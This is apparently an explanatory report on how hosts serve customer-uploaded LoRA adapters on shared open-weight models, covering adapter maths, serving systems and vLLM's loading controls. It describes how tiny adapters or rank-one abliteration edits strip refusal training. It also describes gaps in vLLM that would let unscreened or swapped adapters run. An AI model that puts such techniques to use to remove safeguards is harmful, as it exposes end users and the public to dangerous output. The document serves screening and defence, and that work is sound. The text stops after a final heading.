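# Inference Hosts That Run Customer-Uploaded LoRA Adapters on Shared Open Models

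## What is a LoRA adapter, and how can it take away a model's refusals?

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves. It works only when attached to a particular model, and the combination may then write in a company's house style, sort legal documents, or comply with requests that the original model declined. Several companies run language models on their own machines as a paid service and let customers upload adapters. One loaded copy of a model can serve many customers' adapters, which keeps the service cheap. Under this arrangement, a company may be running a model whose refusals a customer has removed, perhaps without the company's knowledge.

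### Open-weight models and their refusals

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that people often call such models "open source" even though most releases leave out the training data and pipeline. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't undo the release.

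Developers usually make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Most of its core knowledge comes from this stage, according to studies reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Post-training uses far less data and shapes the model's behavior by teaching it to follow instructions, hold a conversation, and decline harmful requests. Refusal training, the part that teaches it to decline, works well against plainly stated requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 open chat models on 100 harmful instructions, and the unmodified models refused nearly all of them.

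A model's learned refusals are stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so anyone who can change the weights can also change the refusals. A LoRA adapter is a compact way to change those weights.

### The formula and the size of an adapter

The method came out of Microsoft. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, without producing another 175 billion numbers for every new task. They froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. For one weight matrix, the correction looks like this:

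W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is a weight matrix of the base model, the open-weight model to which the adapter attaches. It has d_out rows and d_in columns, and it turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers.
- A and B are the adapter's own matrices, and the only ones that change during training. A has r rows and d_in columns. B has d_out rows and r columns.
- BA is their product. It has the same shape as W, so the two add up entry by entry.
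- r is the rank, the inner dimension that A and B share. It is usually far smaller than d_in or d_out.
- α (alpha) is a constant that the adapter's author picks. The fraction α/r sets how strongly the correction counts.
- W′ is the adapted matrix.

B starts as all zeros, so the adapter doesn't change the base model's behavior until training updates B.

Mid-sized models often use matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, which contain 16,777,216 numbers each. A rank-16 adapter for one of these matrices needs 16 × 4,096 numbers for A and as many for B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. The total grows in proportion to the rank. A rank-1 adapter would have 8,192 numbers, and a rank-2,048 adapter would be as large as the matrix it modifies.

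A model contains many such matrices, and an adapter may cover all of them or only a few. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. At rank 16, the same adapter would have about 44 million, roughly half a percent of the model's total. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only some of GPT-3's matrices, which shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

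An adapter this small can make only a limited range of changes. A reduces each incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Whatever the adapter adds to the matrix's output is therefore a mixture of 16 fixed patterns, while full retraining could use 4,096.

Adapters have enough capacity for most post-training. Thinking Machines compared adapters from rank 1 to rank 512 with full retraining and found equal performance on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. In reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and gets a reward for correct answers, even rank 1 matched full retraining. Adapters did worse than full retraining when the training data exceeded their capacity. Refusal training is part of post-training, so an adapter is probably large enough to reverse it.

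### Merged and separate adapters

There are two ways to run a model with an adapter. The operator can do the addition once, store W′ in place of W, and discard A and B. The result, called a merged adapter, has exactly as many weights as the base model, runs at the same speed, and looks like any other full model from outside. Someone who also has the original weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover the change, apart from rounding. A merged copy serves only one adapter. Hu and colleagues noted that an operator can switch adapters by subtracting one correction and adding another, but requests for different adapters then have to be processed one after another.

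The server can instead leave W unchanged and store the adapter separately. For an input x, it computes Wx and (α/r)BAx separately, then adds the results. The output is the same apart from rounding. If the server multiplies x by A first and then by B, the adapter adds only 131,072 multiplications to the 16.8 million already needed for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a server built on this arrangement, with the letters swapped to give xW + xAB. The large calculation, xW, is the same for every customer, so the server can do it for many requests together and add each customer's small correction afterwards. Most of the memory savings come from sharing W. Keeping the correction separate also helps a company that wants to know what it is running, because the customer's change stays in its own file, apart from a base model the company already knows.

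### Why so small a change is enough

An adapter that removes refusals only has to remove the model's tendency to decline requests, because the base model already has the knowledge from pretraining and can already respond helpfully.

The evidence for this picture comes partly from further training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Ten harmful training examples overrode many of the safeguards in both. The models then answered harmful requests of many kinds, including kinds that the examples had never touched. The researchers concluded that the training had added no new behaviour and had broadly removed the guardrails, exposing what lay underneath. (Harmless training data can weaken refusals too,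 though less.)

LoRA adapters can also remove a model's refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used LoRA to do this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center article by Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports that the work cost under $200 on a single graphics card and left the model with a refusal rate of roughly one percent.

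The other route is to edit the weights directly, without training, so that the model no longer forms the internal signal that leads to a refusal. People who publish such models call this abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Arditi and colleagues showed that a rank-one change to the weights nearly eliminated refusals in the 13 models they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Rank one is the lowest rank that the LoRA format can express.

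Their edit worked less well when Llama-2 ran with its standard safety instructions. On a second set of harmful requests, the edited 7-billion-parameter model complied with 79.9% without those instructions and only 22.6% with them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also disputes the claim that one direction inside the model accounts for all refusal. This corrects the theory but gives hosts little reassurance, because a rank-16 adapter can change many directions in every matrix it covers.

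The edit preserves most of the model's abilities. After it, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9, and 90.8 on school mathematics problems, down from 91.2. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in every model family, by 2.3 points for this model. Arditi and colleagues suspect this is because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics the models had learned to refuse.

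Abliteration can change a model's judgement as well as remove its refusals, and ability tests can miss this. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two current models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with abliterated versions of each on predicting whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused the task, so any difference was a side effect. The abliterated versions followed the required format as well as the originals did, but they predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Expressed confidence dropped slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. Both abliterated models came from the same publisher, so another person's edit might have different side effects.

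This is less certain for the very largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that the edit can degrade performance at that scale, but also that researchers have removed refusals in a targeted way from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Hadley knew of no public test on Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, whose weights were released in July 2026.

Developers do not claim that their models will keep refusing after further training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could train its open-weight models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access. Casper and colleagues argue that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can only make this more laborious. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards.

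Removing refusals does not give a model knowledge that the base model lacks. If a developer kept a whole field of dangerous science out of the pretraining data, a model that never refuses may still be unable to give useful answers about it. Casper and colleagues find this kind of filtering promising. However, results so far conflict, and longer training could teach the model some of what was filtered out.

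### Who does what, and why running differs from storing

Five parties stand between an open-weight model and the person who reads its answers.

| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Trains the open-weight model, including its refusals, and publishes the weights |
| Adapter author | Produces the adapter |
| Customer | Uploads the adapter to a host and pays for its use |
| Host | Runs the base model with the adapter on its own machines and sells access |
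| End user | Sends the requests, often through the customer's product |

One person can fill several of these roles. A hobbyist may train an adapter, upload it and be its only user. But the author and the customer may also be strangers. Third parties made the two refusal-free models in Hadley's benchmark, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, and put them on public repositories. Those were whole models, but people can share adapters just as easily. A small firm might download an adapter because it writes livelier fiction, then upload it to a host without testing how it affects refusals. The end user may not know that an adapter is involved. Casper and colleagues observe that long supply chains like this make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

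An inference host computes the model's answers, while a repository only stores a file and distributes copies. The repository receives no prompts and has no part in what happens after the download. To produce any output, the host must combine the base weights, the adapter and the end user's request on machines it controls. It can therefore test the adapted model before taking it live, and it can check the traffic with a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. People who run a downloaded model themselves can easily turn such a filter off, but a customer who only rents access can do so only if the host offers that option.

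Tse and colleagues describe open release as a transfer of control in which the developer gives up the ability to gate access, monitor use or roll back a release, and the capacity for oversight passes downstream. A host has much of that ability over the traffic on its own machines. It also supplies computing power that many customers lack, since the largest open-weight models need more than an individual is likely to own. Unloading an adapter ends the host's service for it at once, whereas deleting one from a repository leaves every downloaded copy working. The customer still keeps the file, however, and can take it elsewhere.

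## How does one server run thousands of adapters on one base model?

Suppose fifty customers have each trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, and a host merges each adapter into a separate copy of the model. At 16 bits per weight, each copy takes up about 16 GB, so fifty take up about 800 GB. The large data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) used in many of the experiments below have 80 GB of memory each, so the copies would fill ten of them and leave no memory for processing requests.

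Separate adapters need far less memory. The model has 32 layers, each with seven large weight matrices. Four are in attention, which relates each word to the words before it, and three are in the feed-forward part, which then processes each word by itself. For each matrix, a rank-16 adapter needs 16 × (d_in + d_out) numbers, where d_in and d_out are the matrix's input and output sizes.

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Rank-16 adapter, total |
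|---|---|---|
| Attention: query, output | 4,096 by 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Attention: key, value | 4,096 by 1,024 | 163,840 |
| Feed-forward: gate, up, down | 4,096 by 14,336 | 884,736 |
| All seven | | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers, this comes to about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB. (The previous section's estimate of 44 million, scaled down from Thinking Machines' count, appears to include the model's output layer.) One base copy and fifty adapters need about 20 GB, which fits on a single GPU. Each further customer adds 84 MB instead of another 16 GB copy of the base model.

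The cost difference is just as large. In *LoRA Exchange (LoRAX)*, a 2023 post from the model-serving company Predibase, Addair and Angus priced a rented Amazon machine for one adapted 7-billion-parameter model at $1.21 an hour. That is about $900 a month, no matter how little the model is used. Fifty such machines would cost about $45,000 a month.

### One batch, step by step

Merged copies waste time as well as memory, because requests for different merged models can't share a batch. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being roughly three-quarters of an English word, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights. It can do this for many requests to the same model together in little more time than for one. *Punica* (Chen, Ye et al., 2023) measured how long one such step takes. With short texts, it took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 for a batch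 of 32. With longer texts, the time doubled from 17 to 34 milliseconds, which is still much faster than handling the 32 requests one by one.

The longer texts take more time because of the key-value (KV) cache. For every token in a text, the model's attention layers compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which they use again when processing each later token. The server stores these lists to avoid recomputing them at each step. In Llama 3.1 8B they come to 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes. A rank-16 adapter therefore takes up as much memory as the cache for 640 tokens, about a page of text.

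The cache grows with the length of each text and the number of requests. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of how data centres serve language models, that long conversations and documents can use tens of gigabytes of GPU memory per session. In the fifty-customer example, an 80 GB GPU would have about 60 GB left for the cache. Adapters loaded on the GPU reduce the memory available for the cache.

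A batch of four requests might contain two for a law firm's adapter, one for a game studio's and one for a tutoring company's.

1. Each request arrives with a prompt and the identifier of an adapter. If that adapter isn't in GPU memory, the server starts copying it there.
2. The server puts the requests in order, so that the law firm's two are next to each other.
3. At the first weight matrix, each request brings a list of 4,096 numbers. The server stacks the four lists and multiplies them by the base matrix in one operation, reading that matrix from memory once.
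4. For each request, the server multiplies the same list by the two small matrices of the customer's own adapter, one after the other.
5. It adds the results of steps 3 and 4, request by request.
6. It does the same at every other matrix. In attention, each request uses only its own part of the KV cache.
7. After the last layer, every request has gained one token. Finished requests leave the batch, waiting ones join, and the cycle starts again.

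Each request passes through only its own customer's adapter. If the game studio's adapter removes refusals, the law firm's users see no difference, even though all four requests went through the same base weights at the same moment. The server does the same arithmetic whatever an adapter has learned. Chen and colleagues filled the adapters in their speed tests with random numbers because the values don't affect speed. A refusal-removing adapter therefore runs as fast as a harmless one of the same shape, and a host can't detect it from the server's performance.

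### S-LoRA

A thousand adapters of 84 MB would fill 84 GB, more than the GPU can hold. The S-LoRA server, which Sheng and colleagues built in 2023, keeps all adapters in the machine's main memory and copies to the GPU only the ones that the current batch uses. A batch of 30 requests uses at most 30 adapters, however many customers the host has. Main memory limits the total number of adapters. The test machines had between 64 and 670 GB of it, and 670 GB would hold almost 8,000 adapters of 84 MB if nothing else used the space. While one batch runs, S-LoRA checks the queue and fetches the adapters that the next batch will need, so most arrive in time.

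This copying fragments the GPU's memory. Adapters have different ranks and texts have different lengths, so the free space is scattered in gaps too small for the next adapter. Reserving a fixed area for adapters instead wastes memory when few are active and keeps requests waiting when many are, according to LMSYS's blog post about the system, *Recipe for Serving Thousands of Concurrent LoRA Adapters*.

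S-LoRA uses Unified Paging, which keeps adapters and the KV cache in one memory pool. The pool is divided into pages of H numbers, where H is the model's hidden size (4,096 in Llama-7B). In each layer, a token's key fills one page and its value fills another. An adapter matrix fills as many pages as its rank. For example, a 500-token text needs 500 pages for its keys in each layer, a rank-16 matrix needs 16, and both can use any free page. In newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B, a key has only 1,024 numbers, so it would not fill a page.

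Scattered pages don't suit standard matrix multiplication routines, which require each matrix to be in one continuous block and all matrices in a batch to be the same size. Padding the smaller adapters with zeros would make the sizes match, but it would waste seven-eighths of the arithmetic for a rank-8 adapter padded to rank 64. Sheng and colleagues instead wrote GPU routines, called kernels, that gather an adapter's scattered pages and accept several ranks in one batch. They use one kernel while the model processes prompts, when each request brings many tokens, and another while it generates text, when each request brings one token at a time.

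Very large models need several GPUs, each holding a slice of every matrix, and the GPUs have to exchange partial results. S-LoRA slices the adapters to match. The GPUs exchange most of the adapter's results while these are still only r numbers wide, and they combine the last exchange with one the base model already needs. For T tokens on N GPUs, the base model's attention block exchanges 2(N−1)TH/N numbers, and the adapters add 5(N−1)Tr/N. The adapters therefore increase the block's traffic by a fraction 5r/(2H), or about 1% at rank r = 16 and model width H = 4,096.

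The experiments used Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and adapters of rank 8 to 64. Most experiments simulated five minutes of traffic, with some adapters much more popular than others and prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with vLLM and PEFT. vLLM, a widely used serving program, did not support adapters at the time, so they ran merged copies side by side. PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, handled one adapter per batch and switched adapters between batches.

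| Model and adapter ranks | Adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM, merged copies | PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, rank 8 | 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| Llama-7B, rank 8 | 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| Llama-7B, rank 8 | 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |
| Llama-7B, ranks 8 to 64 | 5 | 7.48 | 2.04 | 0.74 |
| Llama-7B, ranks 8 to 64 | 2,000 | 6.71 | out of memory | not tested |
| Llama-13B, ranks 16 to 64 | 2 | 4.49 | 3.83 | 0.54 |
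| Llama-13B, ranks 16 to 64 | 1,000 | 3.96 | out of memory | not tested |

*Requests per second on one 80 GB GPU, 2023.*

S-LoRA's throughput fell by about 5% at rank 8 and 10% with mixed ranks when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. It hardly changed between 1,000 and 2,000 adapters, because the number of adapters in any one batch had stopped growing.

There are three reasons to discount these results somewhat. S-LoRA's thirtyfold advantage over PEFT comes partly from optimizations that PEFT lacked and that have nothing to do with adapters. The adapters were also small. Sheng and colleagues describe adapters that cover only the four attention matrices, and at rank 8 on Llama-7B such an adapter takes up about 17 MB, a fifth of the size in the fifty-customer example. Finally, the tests with thousands of adapters used only simulated traffic. The one test on real traffic used records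 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, with about 26 models standing in for adapters.

Merging is still the better choice for a single adapter. In a separate comparison, it beat S-LoRA's method with one adapter but fell behind with more than two, because switching between adapters left the GPU idle.

### Punica and LoRAX

Punica, from the University of Washington and Duke University, came out at about the same time. S-LoRA's kernel for generating tokens is a modified version of an early Punica kernel. Punica is built around a kernel called segmented gather matrix-vector multiplication (SGMV), which groups neighbouring requests for the same adapter into a segment, fetches that adapter's matrices once per segment, and processes all segments in parallel. SGMV runs twice at each weight matrix, once to shrink the vectors to the adapter's rank and once to expand them.

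Punica's kernel took 37 microseconds for one request. For 64 requests, it took 40 microseconds if they all used the same adapter and 116 if each used a different one. Even 116 microseconds adds little to the total running time, because the base multiplication and attention take most of each layer's time. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, Punica produced about 1,044 tokens per second regardless of how the requests were spread over adapters.

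In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, Punica produced at least 441 tokens per second when requests used different adapters, while vLLM produced at most 25. The two performed alike when all requests used the same adapter, so Punica's gain comes from how it handles requests for different adapters. Chen and colleagues report twelve times the throughput of existing systems, while adding 2 milliseconds per token.

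In Punica's tests, copying an adapter from main memory to the GPU took about 2 milliseconds, while a single generation step took about 30. Punica starts the copy when a request arrives and keeps processing other requests in the meantime. The new request joins them at the next step. An adapter that nobody is using needs no GPU memory. Punica's scheduler sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, so lightly used GPUs empty out and the operator can return them to the cloud provider.

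LoRAX turned these ideas into a product. When a request needs an adapter that isn't loaded, LoRAX fetches it from storage. Requests for that adapter wait in their own queue while other requests continue. Addair and Angus put the delay at around 200 milliseconds, a hundred times Punica's figure, probably because Punica's adapters were already in main memory.

LoRAX stores adapters in tiers. When GPU memory runs short, it moves the least recently used adapter to main memory, and from there to disk. If the disk fills up too, LoRAX deletes the file and downloads it again when somebody next requests it. LoRAX also limits how many adapters are active at once and rotates them so that less popular ones get served. After a set period, it replaces the adapter that has been active longest with the one whose requests have waited longest. The operator can lengthen this period to increase total output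 or shorten it to reduce waiting.

Predibase released the program as open source a month later. Addair, Angus and colleagues (2023) reported in *LoRAX* that processing a million tokens took about as long with 32 adapters as with one. With 128 adapters on a 24 GB GPU, each token took 20% longer. A user picks an adapter by adding one parameter to the request, and the announcement's example named an adapter apparently by an outside author. The operator's setup determines whether a stranger can get a server to load an adapter this way. vLLM, which now also serves adapters, has its own controls for this.

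### When too many adapters are active

S-LoRA's steady throughput depends on a few adapters getting most of the requests. Those adapters stay on the GPU, and the rest have little effect on throughput. If hundreds are busy at the same time, the server spends its time moving them in and out of GPU memory.

In *Pin Once, Swap Light*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version of vLLM with a 7-billion-parameter model under conditions that forced constant swapping. Throughput fell from 98 requests per second with 128 adapters to 81 with 256 and 43 with 512. Keeping all the adapters on the GPU didn't help, because they took up memory the KV cache needed, and throughput fell from 78 requests per second to 33 over the same range. They deliberately created this pressure, so an ordinary host may never face it, but the results show that "thousands of adapters" means thousands in storage,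 with far fewer in use at once.

The slowdown can be sudden when requests need more adapters than a busy GPU has room for, because each missing adapter stalls the whole batch while the server fetches it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues call this a residency cliff in *CLIMB*. In their test, the slowest 1% of priority customers' requests waited at least 38.7 seconds for a first token. They reduced this to 13.1 seconds, with the same total throughput, by holding requests for missing adapters in a queue outside the server, letting priority customers through first and rotating the others.

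A host can also fetch adapters before anyone asks for them. In *Predictive-LoRA*, Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to forecast demand from recent use. Its forecasts were right 86% of the time on average, and more often in office hours than at weekends. The median delay for an adapter that had to be loaded fell from 68 to 22 milliseconds, and with 1,000 adapters the server handled 145 requests per second, compared with 95 for S-LoRA. The traffic came from records of Microsoft's Azure Functions, which runs small programs on demand. Each program stood in for an adapter, and demand for real adapters may be harder to predict.

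A high-rank adapter can delay the other requests in its batch, because the whole batch moves forward together and a rank-128 adapter needs eight times the arithmetic of a rank-16 one. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun et al., 2025), from the University of Illinois and Microsoft, describes production systems in which hundreds of adapters share a base model, and criticizes existing servers for batching adapters without regard to rank.

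Separate adapters also make it harder to reuse computation. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and a server normally computes the KV cache for that text once. But an adapter changes the keys and values, so one adapter's cache is wrong for another. *ForkKV* (2026) explains that the server has to compute and store a separate cache of the same text for each adapter. This duplication is worst when several AI agents with different adapters work on the same long document. It doesn't increase the resources an idle adapter uses.

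The most serious limit comes from a change in the models. Many newer open-weight models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few. An adapter for the feed-forward part needs a pair of matrices for every expert. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, list the sizes at rank 64:

| Base model | Experts per layer | Base model size | One rank-64 adapter | Adapters per 100 GB |
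|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 40 GB | 1.58 GB | 63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 128 | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

These sizes seem to cover only the feed-forward matrices. An adapter for the Qwen3 model is a tenth as large as the model. At rank 16 it would still take up about 1.5 GB, and fifty of them would need more memory than the base model. When the same researchers served 256 Mixtral adapters on eight GPUs with too little memory to hold them, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for a first token. Their system, InfiniLoRA, puts the adapters on separate GPUs. The machines that run the base model send intermediate results to those GPUs and get the corrections back while running their own computations. On average, this let the servers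 handle three times as many requests within strict time limits.

This limit largely doesn't apply to refusal-removing adapters, because they can be tiny. The edit that Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusals had rank one. A rank-one adapter on all seven matrices of every layer would be about 5 MB for Llama 3.1 8B and roughly 100 MB for the Qwen3 model. An adapter can also change only attention, so that its size doesn't depend on the number of experts.

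### Making adapters smaller

Some researchers have tried to shrink the adapters themselves. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, looked for what a collection of adapters has in common. They approximate each adapter's product BᵢAᵢ as

BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

where U and V are the same for the whole collection and stay on the GPU. Only Σᵢ, a small square matrix, belongs to adapter i. For a collection of 100 adapters they recommend a shared rank of about 57, so Σᵢ has 3,249 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072, about forty times as many. Larger collections need a larger shared rank, so beyond a hundred or so adapters the method sorts them into clusters, each with its own U and V.

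In one study, researchers trained 1,000 adapters for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, each on a different language task. After compression, the adapters kept at least 99% of their performance, and a server with more than 1,000 of them ran at 80% of its speed with a single adapter. That was 1.6 times the throughput of vLLM with uncompressed adapters. The speed tests used answers of only ten tokens, so loading time affected the results more than it would in ordinary use.

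Li and colleagues got worse results with the method on mathematics and programming. On one set of programming problems, compressed adapters solved between 2.5% and 14%, depending on the shared rank, while the best ordinary adapter solved 27%. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the gap is large. They also object that U and V come from customers' private adapters, and that the host has to recompute them whenever a customer joins or leaves. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues had found no leaks between adapters in a preliminary test. They suggest serving a new adapter uncompressed until a background job compresses it.

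Compression could complicate screening, because a host that tested an adapter on upload and compressed it later would be running something it hadn't tested. The settings that Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues recommend allow a reconstruction error of up to 0.6, where 0 is a perfect copy, so the weights the server uses can differ a lot from those in the customer's file. The researchers measured how well the adapters did their tasks but didn't look at refusals.

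In Li and colleagues' own method, the host trains a shared rank-16 adapter for a whole field, such as mathematics, on public data and keeps it on the GPU. Each customer then trains a rank-one addition to it, which takes up 0.85 MB on Mistral 7B. With 512 customers and constant swapping, this raised vLLM's throughput by 25%. The method only works for customers who train on top of the host's shared adapter, so it wouldn't help with an adapter trained elsewhere and then uploaded.

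### What cheap serving means for screening

For an ordinary model of moderate size, each additional adapter takes up a few dozen megabytes of the host's storage and, when someone uses it, a small share of a GPU that is already running. Reviewing an adapter takes the same amount of work however little anyone uses it.

A reviewer who earned $50 an hour and spent half an hour on each adapter would cost $25 per adapter. That would add less than 3% to the first month's cost of a dedicated machine at Predibase's 2023 price of $900 a month. If fifty customers shared the machine, each one's share would be $18 a month, less than the cost of the review. Reviewing 2,000 adapters, the number in S-LoRA's largest test, would take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. A host that charges by the token earns money only from the adapters people use, so many of those 2,000 would bring in almost nothing.

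Automated checks of uploaded adapters take little computing. A hundred test prompts with 200-token answers come to 20,000 tokens, which Punica's 2023 server would have generated in about 20 seconds on one GPU. Hosts therefore have a strong reason to automate the first check and little excuse for skipping it, though someone still has to look at the adapters that fail.

A server like LoRAX can load an adapter and start answering within a fraction of a second of the first request, too soon for even a 20-second test to finish. The host has to test at upload or accept that the first answers will go out unchecked. It could also delay review until an adapter reaches a minimum level of traffic, so that review costs grow with income, but a customer who wanted only a few dozen harmful answers would never reach that minimum. Customers can also upload new versions as often as they like. Each version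 is a new file with new behaviour, so a host that relies on human reviewers has to pay them again every time.

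## Who can add an adapter to a running vLLM server, and what does it check?

By default, the operator of a vLLM server chooses its adapters before starting it, and nobody can add one while it is running. The operator can turn on runtime loading, but vLLM's developers warn against this wherever strangers can reach the server. vLLM checks that an adapter will run on the base model, but it doesn't check what the adapter makes the model do.

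### Adapters at start-up

The operator lists the adapters in the command that starts the server, giving each one a name and a location, which can be a folder on the machine or a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. As vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains, users select an adapter by putting its name in the request's model field in place of the base model's name. A request for "sql-lora", for example, goes to the base model with an adapter for database queries. vLLM can process it in the same batch as requests for the base model and other adapters.

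By default, vLLM's configuration code allows a maximum adapter rank of 16 and one adapter per batch, which is low for a shared service. A host with many customers would need to raise the batch limit. Operators can also raise the rank limit, and an older version of vLLM offered settings from 1 to 512. The developers advise setting the rank limit to the highest rank among the planned adapters, because a larger value wastes memory. No rank setting keeps out adapters that remove refusals, since rank one can be enough.

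### Loading an adapter at runtime

The operator allows runtime loading by setting the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` when starting the server. This opens two endpoints, or server addresses that accept requests. One loads an adapter, given a name and a path, and the other unloads it. The path can probably be a public Hugging Face repository, because vLLM uses the same function to load adapters at start-up and at runtime.

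A load request can also replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name. Developers use this in reinforcement learning, where the adapter changes at least every few minutes. So if a host screens adapters, an approved name doesn't guarantee that the approved weights are running.

With runtime loading on, the operator can also install resolver plugins, which find an adapter when a request first names it. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes how the folder resolver works:

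1. A request names an adapter that the server hasn't loaded.
2. The resolver looks for a folder of that name inside a directory the operator has chosen.
3. It reads the adapter's settings file and checks the adapter type and base model declared there.
4. If they match, vLLM loads the adapter, answers the request, and keeps the adapter available for later requests.

An ordinary prompt can therefore trigger loading, but only of adapters already in the directory. Whoever can write to that directory decides which adapters the server can run. To withdraw an adapter, the host has to remove its file as well as unload it, because otherwise the next request that names it would load it again.

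Another resolver downloads adapters from Hugging Face. The operator has to enable it explicitly, and it accepts only repositories on the operator's list. When it starts, vLLM logs a warning that remote downloads are not secure and that the plugin isn't intended for production. The code doesn't request a fixed version of the repository, so the repository's owner could change the adapter after the operator approves it.

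### What the warning means for a public host

vLLM's developers say that runtime loading belongs in production only in an "isolated, fully trusted environment". In vLLM's *Security*, they advise operators to let only trusted administrators reach the two loading endpoints. They recommend a reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of the server and decides which requests to pass on.

vLLM's own access control is too simple for a public host. The operator can require an API key, a password sent with each request, but the same key opens both the chat endpoints and the loading endpoints. Some other endpoints need no key at all. One of them, `/invocations`, answers prompts. Another, `/update_weights`, can change the weights of the base model, which would affect every customer on the server.

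vLLM also doesn't record which customer owns an adapter. The server code looks adapters up by name alone, so anyone who can send prompts can use any loaded adapter whose name they know. The endpoint that lists the available models returns every adapter's name and location. A custom resolver can't check ownership either, because vLLM gives it only the names of the adapter and the base model, not the identity of the caller.

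A public host therefore has to put its own software between its customers and vLLM. Customers would send adapters to the host's upload service, which would check each file, record its owner, and store it under a name the host generates. Only the host's software would call the loading endpoints or write to the resolver's directory. A gateway would confirm that each request comes from the adapter's owner or the owner's product, and would forward only prompts.

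This arrangement lets the vLLM server run on an isolated network, as the warning requires. But the adapter still comes from a stranger, and isolating the network doesn't make the file trustworthy.

### What vLLM checks

Before accepting an adapter, vLLM reads its settings file and tries to load its weights. The checks in the vLLM settings code and the vLLM loading code are about compatibility:

| Check | vLLM rejects the adapter if |
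|---|---|
| Settings | The rank, α or the list of target matrices is missing |
| Rank | It is above the server's limit |
| Features | The adapter adds bias terms or uses DoRA, a variant of LoRA |
| Target matrices | The adapter changes a part of the model that doesn't exist or can't take an adapter |
| Vocabulary | An adapter for the model's word table assumes a different vocabulary size |
| Trial load | Loading causes any other error |

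The trial load protects other customers. According to a bug report on GitHub, vLLM 0.4.2 loaded adapters while processing requests, and one faulty adapter made every request in progress fail, including those that used no adapter.

vLLM checks only loosely whether an adapter matches the base model. In vLLM's code, the folder resolver compares the base model's name with the one in the adapter's settings file, but the customer writes that file and can put any name in it. The load endpoint doesn't compare names. An adapter trained for one model can therefore load on another with the same architecture, such as a version with different post-training. vLLM also sets no limit on α, so the adapter's author can make the correction as strong as they like.

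An adapter can pass every check and still make the model produce nonsense. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models come in two layouts. If an operator allows both on one server, vLLM relies on the caller to declare which one an adapter uses. If the caller declares the wrong layout, vLLM puts the weights in the wrong places without raising an error at load time.

vLLM runs these checks without sending the model a prompt, so they can't distinguish an adapter that removes refusals from one that writes database queries. Either will pass if it has a permitted rank and the right matrix names.

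### Why the file format matters

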